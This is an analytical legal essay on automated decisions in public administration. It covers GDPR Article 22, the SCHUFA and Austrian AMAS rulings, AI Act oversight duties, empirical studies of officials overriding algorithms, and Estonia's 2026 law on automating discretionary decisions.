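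With such a law in place, a program may make the first decision, and an official needs to review it only if the person affected asks. Article 22 does not distinguish between bound and discretionary decisions, so a program that calculates a child benefit needs a legal basis for refusing it, as does one that assesses undue hardship. The ban also covers simple software because, as Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains, it depends on whether a person is involved, not on how complex the system is.

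Sweden's general permission to automate does not include a right to human intervention, so a Swedish agency has to find that safeguard elsewhere, perhaps in the ordinary right of appeal. Article 22 also does not expressly require the intervention to come before the decision takes effect. A statute might therefore let a program order the demolition of the garden shed and give the owner a hearing only afterwards, which would hardly be a suitable safeguard.

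### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a bank refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that she would repay and sent the score to the bank, where an employee made the final decision. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number. According to Noguera, companies had generally understood that Article 22 did not apply to them if a human was involved at the last step.

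The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The bank in this case almost always refused customers with a low score. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not provide one because it had never seen the calculation.

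The SCHUFA judgment partly answers an objection that Palmiotto raised in an article accepted for publication a month earlier. She argued that the legal definitions miss many real systems because these assist officials rather than replace them. Such a system can now fall under Article 22, but only if its output largely determines what the official does.

The Court did not set a rate of agreement above which an official "draws strongly" on a program's recommendations, and the rate alone would not settle the matter. Suppose a benefits officer agrees with a program in 95 of 100 cases. She may have copied its recommendations except when they were glaringly wrong, or she may have studied each file and found that the program was usually right. She draws strongly on the program only if she copied its recommendations. To find out which she did, one would need to know what she read, how long she spent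 on each case and what she would have decided without the recommendation.

The speed of a decision can sometimes be enough to show that no human was involved. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, describes a case that Austria's data protection authority dealt with in September 2025. A consumer had applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The authority reconstructed the process, found no human involvement, and prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from supplying scores on that consumer for automated decisions without consent.

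### What the affected person can have explained

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The EU Court interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, which came from Vienna. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment was unfavourable. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not concise and intelligible enough to meet this duty. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

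This kind of explanation suits a credit score better than a discretionary decision. If a customer learns that she would have passed the credit check with €200 more income, she knows what to change. A job seeker who learns that she would have had better chances without a health impairment knows what affected her score, but not why the authority thinks it right to offer her less training for that reason.

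The right can also take years to enforce. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in May 2025 that a credit agency had explained too little to someone who had complained in December 2018. In June 2026, the country's Supreme Administrative Court narrowed access to the right (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). It annulled a ruling in favour of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had requested in 2019, because the lower court had not established that anyone took a particular decision about him based on that score. The mere possibility of such a decision was not enough. People who never learn why a company or authority turned them down may find it hard to identify one.

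### People and interests outside Article 22

Article 22 protects only the person whose data the system processes. Limited companies are not covered, so a bakery run as a company cannot rely on the article if a program refuses it a market stall, although a baker trading in her own name probably can. The article also does not apply if a program sets a speed limit or closes a road using only traffic counts, because those counts contain no personal data.

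Article 22 also does not cover people harmed by somebody else's permit, such as neighbours when tree felling is wrongly permitted. They have to rely on national administrative law. Austria's constitution provides a broader starting point, because it entrusts the administration to elected and appointed officers who are bound by instructions and responsible to their superiors. This implies, at least in principle, that people exercise administrative powers, regardless of whose data a program uses.

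The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 on 19 November 2025 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The change has not been adopted, and the Council and the European Parliament have to agree on a text first. The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported a week later that the Parliament still had no position.

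The present text is worded as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The Commission's version would instead list the conditions under which such decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. Interviewed for *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights objects that a company could then justify automation merely by building its service around it. This is a serious concern for loans and insurance, but it matters much less for public authorities, which rely on the exception for national law. The Commission proposed to leave that exception largely as it is.

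### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

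These rules do not ban full automation. Article 14 is mainly a design requirement, and the oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A benefits office could arguably comply by assigning an official who monitors the refusal rate, examines unusual results and can switch the program off, even if she never opens an ordinary file. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must, as a rule, confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The drafters did not extend this requirement to refused benefits.

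The AI Act classes as high-risk the public systems that assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, and many used in education, policing, asylum, visas and residence permits. It does not list building permits, market stalls or logging permits. Ordinary expert systems also fall outside the Act, even if they decide about benefits. A fully automated refusal by an expert system may therefore breach Article 22 of the GDPR even though Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply. If a language model recommends refusals to an attentive official, Article 14 may apply without any breach of Article 22.

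Pavlidis and Kastanas (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, ask whether the Act's approach to risk fits the administrative principle of proportionality. It fits loosely at best, because the Act classifies systems by their field of use before anyone applies, whereas proportionality concerns a measure's effect on a particular person. A system could fully meet the human oversight requirements of Article 14 and still stop rent support for a woman who is about to give birth.

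The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (De Smedt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI*). Stand-alone systems include software that assesses benefit claims or visa applications. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării* explains that the delay should allow time to finish technical standards first.

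### Three groups of job seekers

Austria's employment service decides what help to offer an unemployed person, from a job application course to expensive vocational training. It has a limited budget and considerable freedom in spending it. In 2016 it began developing the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS, from its German initials), and it planned to require counsellors to use the system from January 2021.

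The court file, in Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), lists what the system used: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of unemployment. It did not take account of motivation, addiction, debts or housing. From these data AMAS calculated the probability that a person would work a certain number of days within a certain period:

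$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *z* is a sum of points for the person's characteristics, which the developers derived from the records of earlier job seekers. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018), by the developers Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, describes one version of the model. That version deducted 0.14 for being a woman and a further 0.15 for care duties, but only for women, because care duties had no negative effect in the men's records.

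Suppose Peter and Maria have the same training, career and health, both look after small children, and Peter's *z* is 0.80. His probability of working at least 90 days in the next seven months is 69%. Maria's *z* is 0.80 − 0.14 − 0.15 = 0.51, which gives 62%. People with a probability above 66% belonged to the high group, so Peter is in the high group and Maria in the medium group.

This could help Maria, since the service planned to give the medium group the most support and expected the high group to find work quickly anyway. Under a second forecast, covering two years, people with less than a 25% chance of 180 days' work went into the low group. They could still use 90–95% of the support measures but not the expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. The deduction could push a woman just below that limit,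 and she could then lose a course because employers had hired fewer women like her in the past.

The counsellor was supposed to prevent this by discussing the result with the job seeker, considering what AMAS had left out and making the final assignment. If the job seeker disagreed with her assessment, the counsellor had to record that in the support agreement.

### The ban and three judgments

In August 2020, the data protection authority prohibited the use of AMAS from its planned starting date unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. It argued that the statute allowed the service to process the data but did not mention profiling, which produces new information about a person. It also considered the result an automated decision, because only internal guidelines gave the counsellor the last word and counsellors with little time might simply adopt the score.

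The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement, and found that the guidelines clearly left the decision to the counsellors. It considered whether counsellors would follow those guidelines a separate matter.

Three years later, and two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment. It rejected the authority's first argument, because the statute described the service's task and the permitted data clearly enough for ordinary processing. It accepted much of the second. The counsellor's final say did not take AMAS outside Article 22, just as the bank employee's final decision had not taken SCHUFA's score outside it. The guidelines and training might show that counsellors did not rely solely on the score, but the score could still be decisive for the group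 in which a job seeker was placed. If it was, the service needed a law that authorised automated decisions with safeguards, and the court could see none in the employment service statute. It sent the case back because nobody had established which other factors counsellors would consider or how much these would count.

The Austrian court's extension of SCHUFA to the employment office is convincing, although the fit is imperfect. In SCHUFA, the EU Court was worried about splitting a decision between two companies, neither of which could explain all of it. In Austria, the same public body ran the model and employed the counsellors, so it could explain both parts. But if a counsellor merely copies the score, the job seeker is no better off when the same body employs the counsellor and runs the model.

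On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service again, this time after examining the counsellors' role in detail. According to PPC Land, several facts persuaded the court. Counsellors held a personal interview before every assignment and had to depart from the calculated value if their own assessment differed. The system could not overwrite their corrections. They could read an explanation of each classification and ask a specially trained colleague to check a result that looked implausible. Managers could see how often counsellors made changes and step in if a counsellor accepted every result. The court found no indication that counsellors would still treat the score as decisive.

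These safeguards are much better than a bare statement that a person decides. But the court was assessing a plan for compulsory use that the service had never carried out, and a plan cannot show what counsellors do when they are short of time. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) see risks in the Austrian system for transparency, procedural fairness and data protection, and the ruling on Article 22 removes only part of that concern. A counsellor who is free to correct Maria's score may still not notice that the model treats her care duties differently from Peter's.

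The court did not allow an ordinary further appeal, but the authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The ruling came too late to save the project. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the service's head, Johannes Kopf, said the ban had also covered storing the data, so the service deleted everything in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested. He ruled out reviving AMAS and said one would probably use AI today instead of the old regression.

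### How often officials correct the advice

Poland ran a similar system for several years, and its records show how AMAS could have turned out. From 2014, a program sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in 0.58% of cases.

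A rate that low limits how many mistakes the clerks could have corrected. If the program put 10% of people in an unsuitable profile, it made 1,000 mistakes among 10,000 people, while the clerks changed 58 profiles. Even if every change was right, they corrected fewer than 6% of the mistakes. The low rate would be reassuring only if the program made mistakes about as rarely as the clerks changed profiles, which is hard to believe of a questionnaire used to predict someone's working life.

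American child protection workers did considerably better. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate. A program showed them risk scores, but a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of them. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what they had heard from the caller and with records on the family.

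*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third were civil servants. Each experiment gave people a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and varied whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but people may still be equally poor at rejecting bad advice from either source. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily if it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not, possibly because they remembered a recent national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits.

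The most worrying result for Maria comes from a study by the European Commission's own research centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between candidates for jobs and loans with help from an AI recommendation. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Few could have spotted it from a single recommendation, because a preference for men shows only across many cases.

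The studies are hard to compare because decisions about invented candidates in an experiment have no consequences for real people. Still, the difference between Poland and Allegheny County is plausible. Officials seem to catch errors when they have information that the program lacks and a practical opportunity to use it. They are much less likely to catch a systematic fault in the model. Authorities should check for such faults themselves, for example by comparing results for men and women, rather than rely on counsellors to find them in individual interviews.

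### If the official only approves

Critics argue that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. As a result, he argues, the policies give authorities a reason to use flawed systems and let them blame the overseeing official when those systems fail. Italy's condition of a human contribution is open to this objection, because a signature is easy to obtain and it is hard to tell from one whether the official reviewed the decision.

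Token human review can also weaken the affected person's legal protection. If a program alone refuses a claimant's benefit, Article 22 gives her the right to have a person intervene. She loses that right if an official glances at the same refusal for ten seconds and a court accepts that as genuine involvement, even though nobody has considered her case any more carefully. Under SCHUFA, it matters how strongly the official relied on the output, which reduces this risk, but she first has to find out that the official relied on it at all. The Norwegian ombudsman has suggested a right to an explanation even when a system only recommends an outcome, which would help her find out.

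Green proposes requiring authorities to justify using an algorithm before they introduce it, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. For a discretionary decision, that evidence could come from test files. An authority might add 50 files with a known mistake to a month's work, including one for a claimant whose flat has burned down but whom the program treats as housed. Catching 45 would show that the officials' involvement is real, but if they catch only three, the authority should not call it oversight, whatever the guidelines say.

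A counsellor could also write down her own assessment before she sees the score. She then cannot copy the score, and any disagreement shows up on the screen. This takes longer than approving a finished proposal and gives up much of the saving that made the program attractive. An authority can reasonably decide that a €20 correction to a heating allowance does not justify the extra time. It should then ask parliament to permit a fully automated decision with a review on request, so that the claimant at least knows that no one has read her file yet.

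Defenders of requiring a human can also make an argument that does not depend on error rates. Maria can tell a counsellor, even one who accepts nearly every score, that her mother has moved in and will look after the children, which AMAS had no field to record. That conversation is quite useful if the counsellor may act on it and has twenty minutes for the interview, but almost useless if the interview lasts only four minutes.

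## Estonia's bill to allow automated discretion

The chance to talk to an official was also a central safeguard in a draft law that Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs prepared in October 2025. The draft would have let every authority automate its decisions, including discretionary ones. Parliament passed the resulting bill, 866 SE, on 17 June 2026 by 46 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions, according to Riigikogu's *Protokoll nr 110* (2026). The version it passed, however, lets an authority automate a discretionary decision only where a separate statute provides for it.

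Most of the arguments for and against the bill concern the earlier version, but they will come up again whenever a ministry asks parliament for one of those separate statutes.

### Two earlier texts

Estonian authorities were automating decisions long before the bill. ERR's *Riigi plaan*, a news report from December 2025, gives income tax refunds and child benefits as examples. A few fields, such as taxation, had their own provisions on automation, but there was no general provision. Authorities in other fields relied on a legal basis they derived indirectly.

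The strictest attempt at a general rule was a 2021 draft that required a legal basis for automation and forbade it wherever the decision involved discretion or an indefinite legal concept. It was broader than the German ban, which does not cover most indefinite concepts. Under the draft, if a child benefit statute had used the words "permanently lives", an official would have had to handle every application, even from families who had never moved.

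Bill 634 SE, from 2022, was more permissive. It would have let an authority automate discretionary decisions in typical cases if it wrote rules for them, but not in atypical cases. For example, a library could have automated fines under a rule that readers pay 20 cents a day for a late book, up to €5, but a librarian would have had to decide the case of a reader whose books had burned in a house fire. This is close to what the Supreme Court allowed a year later in its Päraküla judgment on logging permits. The bill lapsed when parliament's term ended, according to Tartu Ülikooli õigusteaduskond's *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026), the University of Tartu law faculty's opinion to the ministry on the new draft.

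### The ministry's case

The new draft dropped the distinction between typical and atypical cases. It added a section 7¹ to the Administrative Procedure Act, under which an authority could issue administrative acts and take procedural steps automatically without needing permission from the statute governing its field. The ministry said expressly that this covered decisions involving discretion and indefinite legal concepts.

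The ministry reasoned, in a passage the Tartu faculty quotes, that software can make a discretionary decision if people have turned the relevant considerations into standard rules. The number of possible outcomes is then limited, and the program picks the one that fits. The ministry gave the example of a program that could decide whether to charge interest on a late tax payment, based on the length of the delay, whether it was repeated and the taxpayer's history.

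If each of these three factors has three levels, such as a delay of under 10 days, 10 to 30 days, or longer, there are 27 combinations, and an official can choose an outcome for each in advance. Suppose Mart, who works on a trawler, pays 20 days late. Interest is €6 a day, he has been late once before, and his record is otherwise good. The official chose to charge half the interest for that combination, so the program charges Mart €60. Mart was late because the trawler's engine failed at sea, which might have persuaded an official to charge nothing, but the program doesn't take this into account.

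Margreth Adamson, an adviser at the ministry, told ERR that this method suited the simpler discretionary decisions, such as registering library readers, removing them from the register and calculating library fines. She said the ministry wanted to automate as much as possible, and she did not accept that such decisions would no longer be discretionary in the strict sense. She has a point, since somebody weighs the considerations when filling in the 27 outcomes. But that person does not know about Mart's engine, and the draft, unlike the 2022 bill, did not require the program to leave unusual cases alone.

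The ministry also rightly observed that procedures run by people can be flawed. That is a good reason to automate the calculation of interest, but a less persuasive one for automating the exceptions, because an official who hears about the engine is more likely to get Mart's case right than a program without that information.

### What a person could ask for

The ministry relied heavily on the right to be heard. Before an authority charges interest or imposes another burden, it has to tell the person what it intends to do. Adamson said the person would have about 10 to 14 days to object. If the person objected, the automatic procedure would stop and an official would take over.

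This protects people better than a review after the decision, and it adds little burden when nobody objects. But the circumstance that makes a case unusual may also keep the person from answering. If the notice reaches Mart's inbox on the first day of the delay, the 14 days run out while he is still at sea, and the program decides without his answer. He can still complain when he gets home. That is probably acceptable when €60 is at stake, but it would not be if a forest had been felled.

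The ministry did not think every decision needed a hearing. According to ERR, its explanatory memorandum gave data updates and simple technical changes as examples of decisions that might not need one, because they do not directly affect anyone's rights. Such changes will not always be easy to identify. Correcting an address looks technical, but a family may lose its child benefit if the new address is abroad.

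Section 7¹ also gives people a right to personal contact with an official and requires the authority to tell them about it. The Tartu faculty doubted that this wording was clear enough. Data protection law requires a chance to contest the decision, and a phone call with someone who can only read out the result does not provide one. For burdensome decisions, the right to be heard largely addresses this problem, because an official decides the case if the person objects. The bill also requires humans to handle reopened cases and administrative appeals.

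According to the Riigikogu's English account of the vote, the person should also be able to find out why the authority decided as it did and how to challenge the decision. In the version that the Tartu faculty examined, an automated decision had to name the databases and information systems used to make it. This would help someone who suspects an outdated entry, but it would not help Mart much, because the tax register that the program consulted was correct and his problem was a fact missing from it.

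Another law that parliament passed on the same day makes these safeguards within the authority more important. It raises administrative court fees by an average of 200%, although people with little money can still get financial aid. If the fee for Mart's complaint were €20, an average increase would take it to €60, the whole amount in dispute. The same law lets administrative courts decide clear-cut cases without a hearing. In disputes over small sums, the official who handles the administrative appeal will often be the last, and sometimes the only, person to consider the case.

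### The objections of the Supreme Court and the Tartu faculty

The Supreme Court objected that an authority cannot automate decisions under every rule that grants discretion, that a program may fail to detect a special case, and that the safeguards take effect only after an error has occurred. The ministry's reasoning contains a partial answer to each objection. The ministry had in mind decisions whose considerations can be standardised, expected precise algorithms and good data to identify the relevant circumstances, and kept the requirement of a hearing before burdensome decisions. But the text of the October draft did not limit automation to standardised decisions, and the hearing does little to prevent a permit from being wrongly granted.

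The University of Tartu's law faculty concluded in its opinion of 6 February 2026 that the October draft complied with the constitution only in appearance. Under Estonia's constitution, a law that gives an authority power must be more precise the more seriously it affects people's rights. The draft treated all decisions alike, whether they concerned a library fine or the withdrawal of a business licence. It also did not distinguish between a program that only formats a decision and one that determines its content. Parliament would have approved automation in general and left each authority to choose where to use it, how far to take it and with what technology.

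The ministry had written that automation was voluntary for authorities and that its effects would depend on how widely they used it. This supports the faculty's objection, because nobody could say in advance what parliament was approving. The faculty also criticized the lack of an estimate of the cost of maintaining and securing the systems. If every authority buys its own software, the state has many more suppliers to check for hidden functions that serve a foreign government or a company.

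The faculty's argument about how automated decisions work is more open to dispute. It says an official evaluates the circumstances and can explain why some of them mattered, whereas a program sorts cases into predefined categories. One can say which rule the program applied, but usually not why that rule is right for this person. This is a fair description of Mart's €60, but also of an official who looks up the same table and copies the result. The faculty compares the program with an official who does the job properly, while the ministry compares it with how officials actually work.

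The faculty could cite the Päraküla judgment on learning systems. In it, the Supreme Court left open whether important decisions by self-learning algorithms may sometimes need their own procedural authorisation under the constitution, even where data protection law does not require one. A single technology-neutral clause may not satisfy such a requirement, since the ministry wanted it to cover both a 27-row table and a system whose rules nobody has written down.

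The opinion also discusses supervision that the authority starts on its own initiative. A program can compare drone, satellite or aerial images with earlier data, find apparent violations across the whole country, and issue orders or penalty payments. The owner of an unlawful garden shed would then receive a demolition order without anyone having suspected him of anything. The faculty cites an article by Mikiver, who co-wrote the 2020 study on algorithmic decisions, and N. Siitam. Mikiver and Siitam argue that such mass comparison of personal data intrudes deeply on privacy, and that general powers written for individual cases do not permit it.

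The faculty cites as a warning SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from several public bodies to identify people who might be misusing benefits or evading taxes. In February 2020 the Hague District Court held that SyRI violated the right to private life because people could not know which risk indicators it used and the statute gave the state excessively broad powers to link data. The ruling supports the faculty's view that a legal basis can be too general even if parliament has approved it. It is less relevant to automated decisions, because SyRI flagged people for investigation rather than deciding their cases. The faculty also says that SyRI caused some families to lose benefits and even their children, but this harm is more commonly associated with a separate Dutch scandal over childcare benefits.

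The draft allowed automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, if the person consented. The faculty objected that consent to a public authority is rarely free, because the two sides are not equals. A disabled applicant who can have an automated answer today or wait two months for an official will probably agree to almost anything. The faculty also feared that an authority with a general power to automate under national law might overlook its separate duties under the EU's AI Act.

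### The change of course

The bill that the government sent to parliament already restricted automation. Illimar Pärnamägi, head of the ministry's public law division, told the constitutional committee on 4 June 2026 that an authority could not automate a decision if its legal basis contained discretion or an indefinite legal concept, unless a statute separately allowed it (minutes, Riigikogu, 2026). This met much of the Tartu faculty's objection, because parliament would have had to consider each field before allowing such decisions to be automated there.

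The bill passed its first reading on 6 May. The committee invited Ivo Pilving, chair of the Supreme Court's Administrative Law Chamber, to a hearing on it, according to the minutes of 2 June (Riigikogu, 2026). Two days later the committee had to choose between competing amendments on discretion.

The ministry now considered its own restriction too strict. Pärnamägi argued that indefinite legal concepts are open to interpretation, and that their mere presence in a statute could block automation even where it was possible. He proposed keeping the restriction only for discretion. The committee agreed by 6 votes to none. Priit Sibul of the conservative Isamaa party abstained.

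Isamaa wanted to ban automation wherever an authority exercises discretion or interprets an indefinite legal concept. The committee rejected the proposal by 6 votes to 1. When the chairman, Ando Kiviberg, asked whether the ministry's amendment solved the same problem, Pärnamägi said it did, in a less restrictive way.

The two amendments differ less on discretion than the votes suggest, because Isamaa's ban would have been an ordinary statute, and a later parliament could have made an exception to it in any field. The main difference concerns indefinite legal concepts. Suppose 10,000 families apply for a benefit for children who "permanently live" in Estonia, and the meaning of those words matters in only 100 cases. Isamaa's version would have required an official for all 10,000 applications, while the ministry's version doesn't require one even for the 100. The Finnish rules separate the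 easy applications from the hard ones, but neither amendment does.

### A seal in place of a signature

The committee spent much of its discussion on the electronic seal, a mark that ties a document to the authority that issued it. An official signs an electronic decision with a personal PIN code, but nobody signs an automated one. An early version of the bill required a seal. The ministry removed the requirement because the Administrative Procedure Act already had a general rule on seals, but the Supreme Court asked parliament to restore it.

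Many Estonian decisions exist first as data in an information system. Pärnamägi showed the committee a motor vehicle tax decision in this form, with its content, addressee, date and payment deadlines. The decision is already valid, and the system adds a seal only when somebody downloads it as a separate document. If the program decides on 20 December, the law changes on 1 January and the owner downloads the file on 15 January, the seal is dated 15 January, when different rules apply.

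Pärnamägi did not see a problem, because every administrative act already has to state its date and falsifying it is a crime. Erik Janson, who also answered the committee's technical questions, added that security standards for the database protect the record against changes. He admitted that nobody had assessed in detail what automatic sealing would cost, and thought it could require considerable development work. Sibul preferred to leave the bill as it was.

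The committee voted 6 to 1 for a compromise under which an automated administrative act must carry a seal unless the Act allows the authority to notify the person informally. Pärnamägi had explained that the rules on notification are looser for favourable decisions, so the exception probably covers many permits. Neighbours who dispute a permit may therefore have to rely on the database to prove what the program decided and when, although they have at least as much reason as a taxpayer to want an independent record.

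### What the Act leaves to programs

The Act is stricter on discretion than the Päraküla judgment, which did not require a special statute for standard discretionary decisions. Section 7¹ requires one even for decisions that follow the same pattern every time. For example, a library can let a program decide whether to waive a €3 fine only if a statutory provision allows it.

The Act allows much more automation of decisions that depend on indefinite legal concepts. Suppose a statute requires the authority to recover a benefit if the recipient was grossly negligent. The authority has no discretion once that condition is met, so under the general power a program may decide that a woman who misread a form was grossly negligent and order her to repay €900. The library cannot automate its €3 decision on the same basis, although the repayment decision needs at least as much judgement and matters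 far more to the person concerned. The difference depends on the statute's wording, as it does in Germany.

The woman still has the right to be heard, and under Päraküla the decision is unlawful if the program cannot assess negligence. The amendment removed only the need for a separate statute and did not lower the standard for the decision. An authority that reads the general power as permission to simplify the legal test would repeat the Environmental Board's mistake.

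Whether the Board needs a special statute to automate its decisions depends on whether they involve discretion. "Environmental danger" is an indefinite legal concept, and the Board might argue that it has no choice left once it knows whether a felling is dangerous. But the Supreme Court treated the protection of a green network as broadly discretionary where the municipality had set no conditions. On that view, the Board needs a special statute before its program may register a clear-cut in such an area, and even with one it would still have to assess the effect on the network. Better data would make that assessment easier. On the day of the vote, parliament also required the authorities to enter areas meant to offset damage to nature in EELIS, the nature database, where a program can find them.

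The Taxation Act may already serve as the special statute for tax interest, because it permits automated decisions in general terms. But section 7¹ refers to automation in the cases and by the procedure laid down in a special statute. A general permission that mentions neither discretion nor a procedure for exercising it might not be enough, so automated decisions on tax interest, the ministry's own example, could be challenged in court.

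Parliament can also avoid the question by removing the discretion. Its amendments to the Building Code, passed at the same sitting, automatically treat buildings from before 22 July 1995 as lawful. A program therefore needs only the year of construction to determine that a garden shed built without a permit in 1990 is lawful. If the shed was built between 22 July 1995 and July 2015, the owner can have it legalised if it is safe. Safety is an indefinite concept, so section 7¹ would probably let a program decide on it, provided that the program could get the necessary information about the shed's condition.

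By contrast, the legislature gave authorities discretion to permit public sports and recreational facilities in coastal zones where building is normally forbidden. Such a decision takes less time and money than changing a plan. Section 7¹ alone does not allow an authority that receives 30 applications for beach volleyball courts to have a program decide them.

Requests for special statutes will probably follow. At the same sitting, parliament voted €10.98 million for Eesti.ai, a national AI programme partly meant to make the public sector more efficient. The protection a special statute offers depends on its content. It could name the decisions that may be automated, describe the typical case and require an official to decide the rest. It could also simply say that the authority may decide automatically, and passing such statutes in one field after another would in effect restore the October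 draft. Parliament passed 28 acts that day, and Riigikogu names members who spoke in the debates on several of them, but none for this act.

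## Recognising a case that the system should not decide

Estonia's parliament could include the division from the Päraküla judgment in the special statutes it writes on automated discretion, so that a program decides standard cases and an official decides atypical ones. Either an official or the program would then have to sort the cases first. If an official sorts them, she has to read every file, and automation saves little. If the program sorts them, it has to recognise cases that its designers did not foresee, often from data that omit the fact that makes a case unusual.

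Suppose a city has discretion to pay a grant to households that struggle with heating costs. Applicants enter their income, household size, floor area and last winter's heating bill on a form. Jonas, who lives alone on a low income, turned his heating off in December because he could not afford it. He reports a bill of €180, when the average is €1,200, and the program refuses him because his heating costs are so low. Every entry on his form is correct, but the form has no field for the reason his bill is low.

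### Vehicles in the park

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car, because the people who made the rule were thinking of traffic and may never have considered toys.

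Hart gave two reasons why drafters cannot prevent such doubts. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aim is partly unsettled. The drafters of the park rule decided that quiet matters more than the convenience of drivers, but they did not decide how much quiet to give up for children who enjoy toy cars. A longer rule could exempt toys, but the word "toy" also has an open texture, and it would be unclear whether the exemption covered a child's petrol-driven quad bike.

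Hart still thought rules were useful. Most cases fall within a rule's settled core, which is why a program can decide them. The park's rule could also define "vehicle" as anything with wheels. In Hart's view, this makes the rule certain, but it also decides cases before anyone knows their details. An expert system does the same unless somebody designs it to leave some cases undecided.

The American legal scholar Lon Fuller raised an objection that is more troubling for anyone designing such an exit. In a 1958 reply to an earlier essay in which Hart had used the park example, Fuller imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, so the doubt comes only from the purpose of the rule. A program might stop at the toy car because it fits none of the categories on the form, but it would process the truck as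 a routine refusal. Jonas's case resembles the truck, because €180 is undoubtedly a low bill.

### How German tax offices sort returns

German tax offices have used a program to sort income tax returns for well over a decade. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the audit office of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), describes a filter that searches each return for signs that the state might lose tax. If the filter finds none, section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code allows the tax office to issue the assessment without any official learning what the return contains. If a taxpayer reports something for the first time, or a figure differs greatly from last year's, the filter produces a prompt. An official then takes over, but is generally supposed to deal only with the prompts.

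A filter that looks for lost revenue protects the state better than it protects taxpayers. If a nurse never claims her travel costs, she pays too much tax every year, but the filter will probably let her return through.

Besides a filter, section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code requires the tax administration to select enough returns at random for officials to examine in full. Officials must also check the returns that the filter picks out and be able to pull any other return themselves, and the administration must review the whole system regularly. Random selection is particularly valuable because a return with a peculiarity that nobody foresaw is as likely to be sampled as any other.

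Section 150(7) lets taxpayers help identify these cases by requiring the return to have a space for information that they think calls for an official. Tax advisers had asked for this field so that they and their clients could avoid fully electronic processing, according to *Freitextfeld in Steuererklärungen*, a notice from the Cologne chamber of tax advisers (Steuerberaterkammer Köln). The tax software company SteuerGo warns on its help page *Nachricht ans Finanzamt* that an entry always sends the return to an official, which may take longer.

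This is a good way to handle unforeseen facts, because the program only has to detect that the field is not empty, without interpreting the entry. But the taxpayer has to realise that something about her case is unusual. A similar field on the city's form would help Jonas only if he knew that a low bill counted against him.

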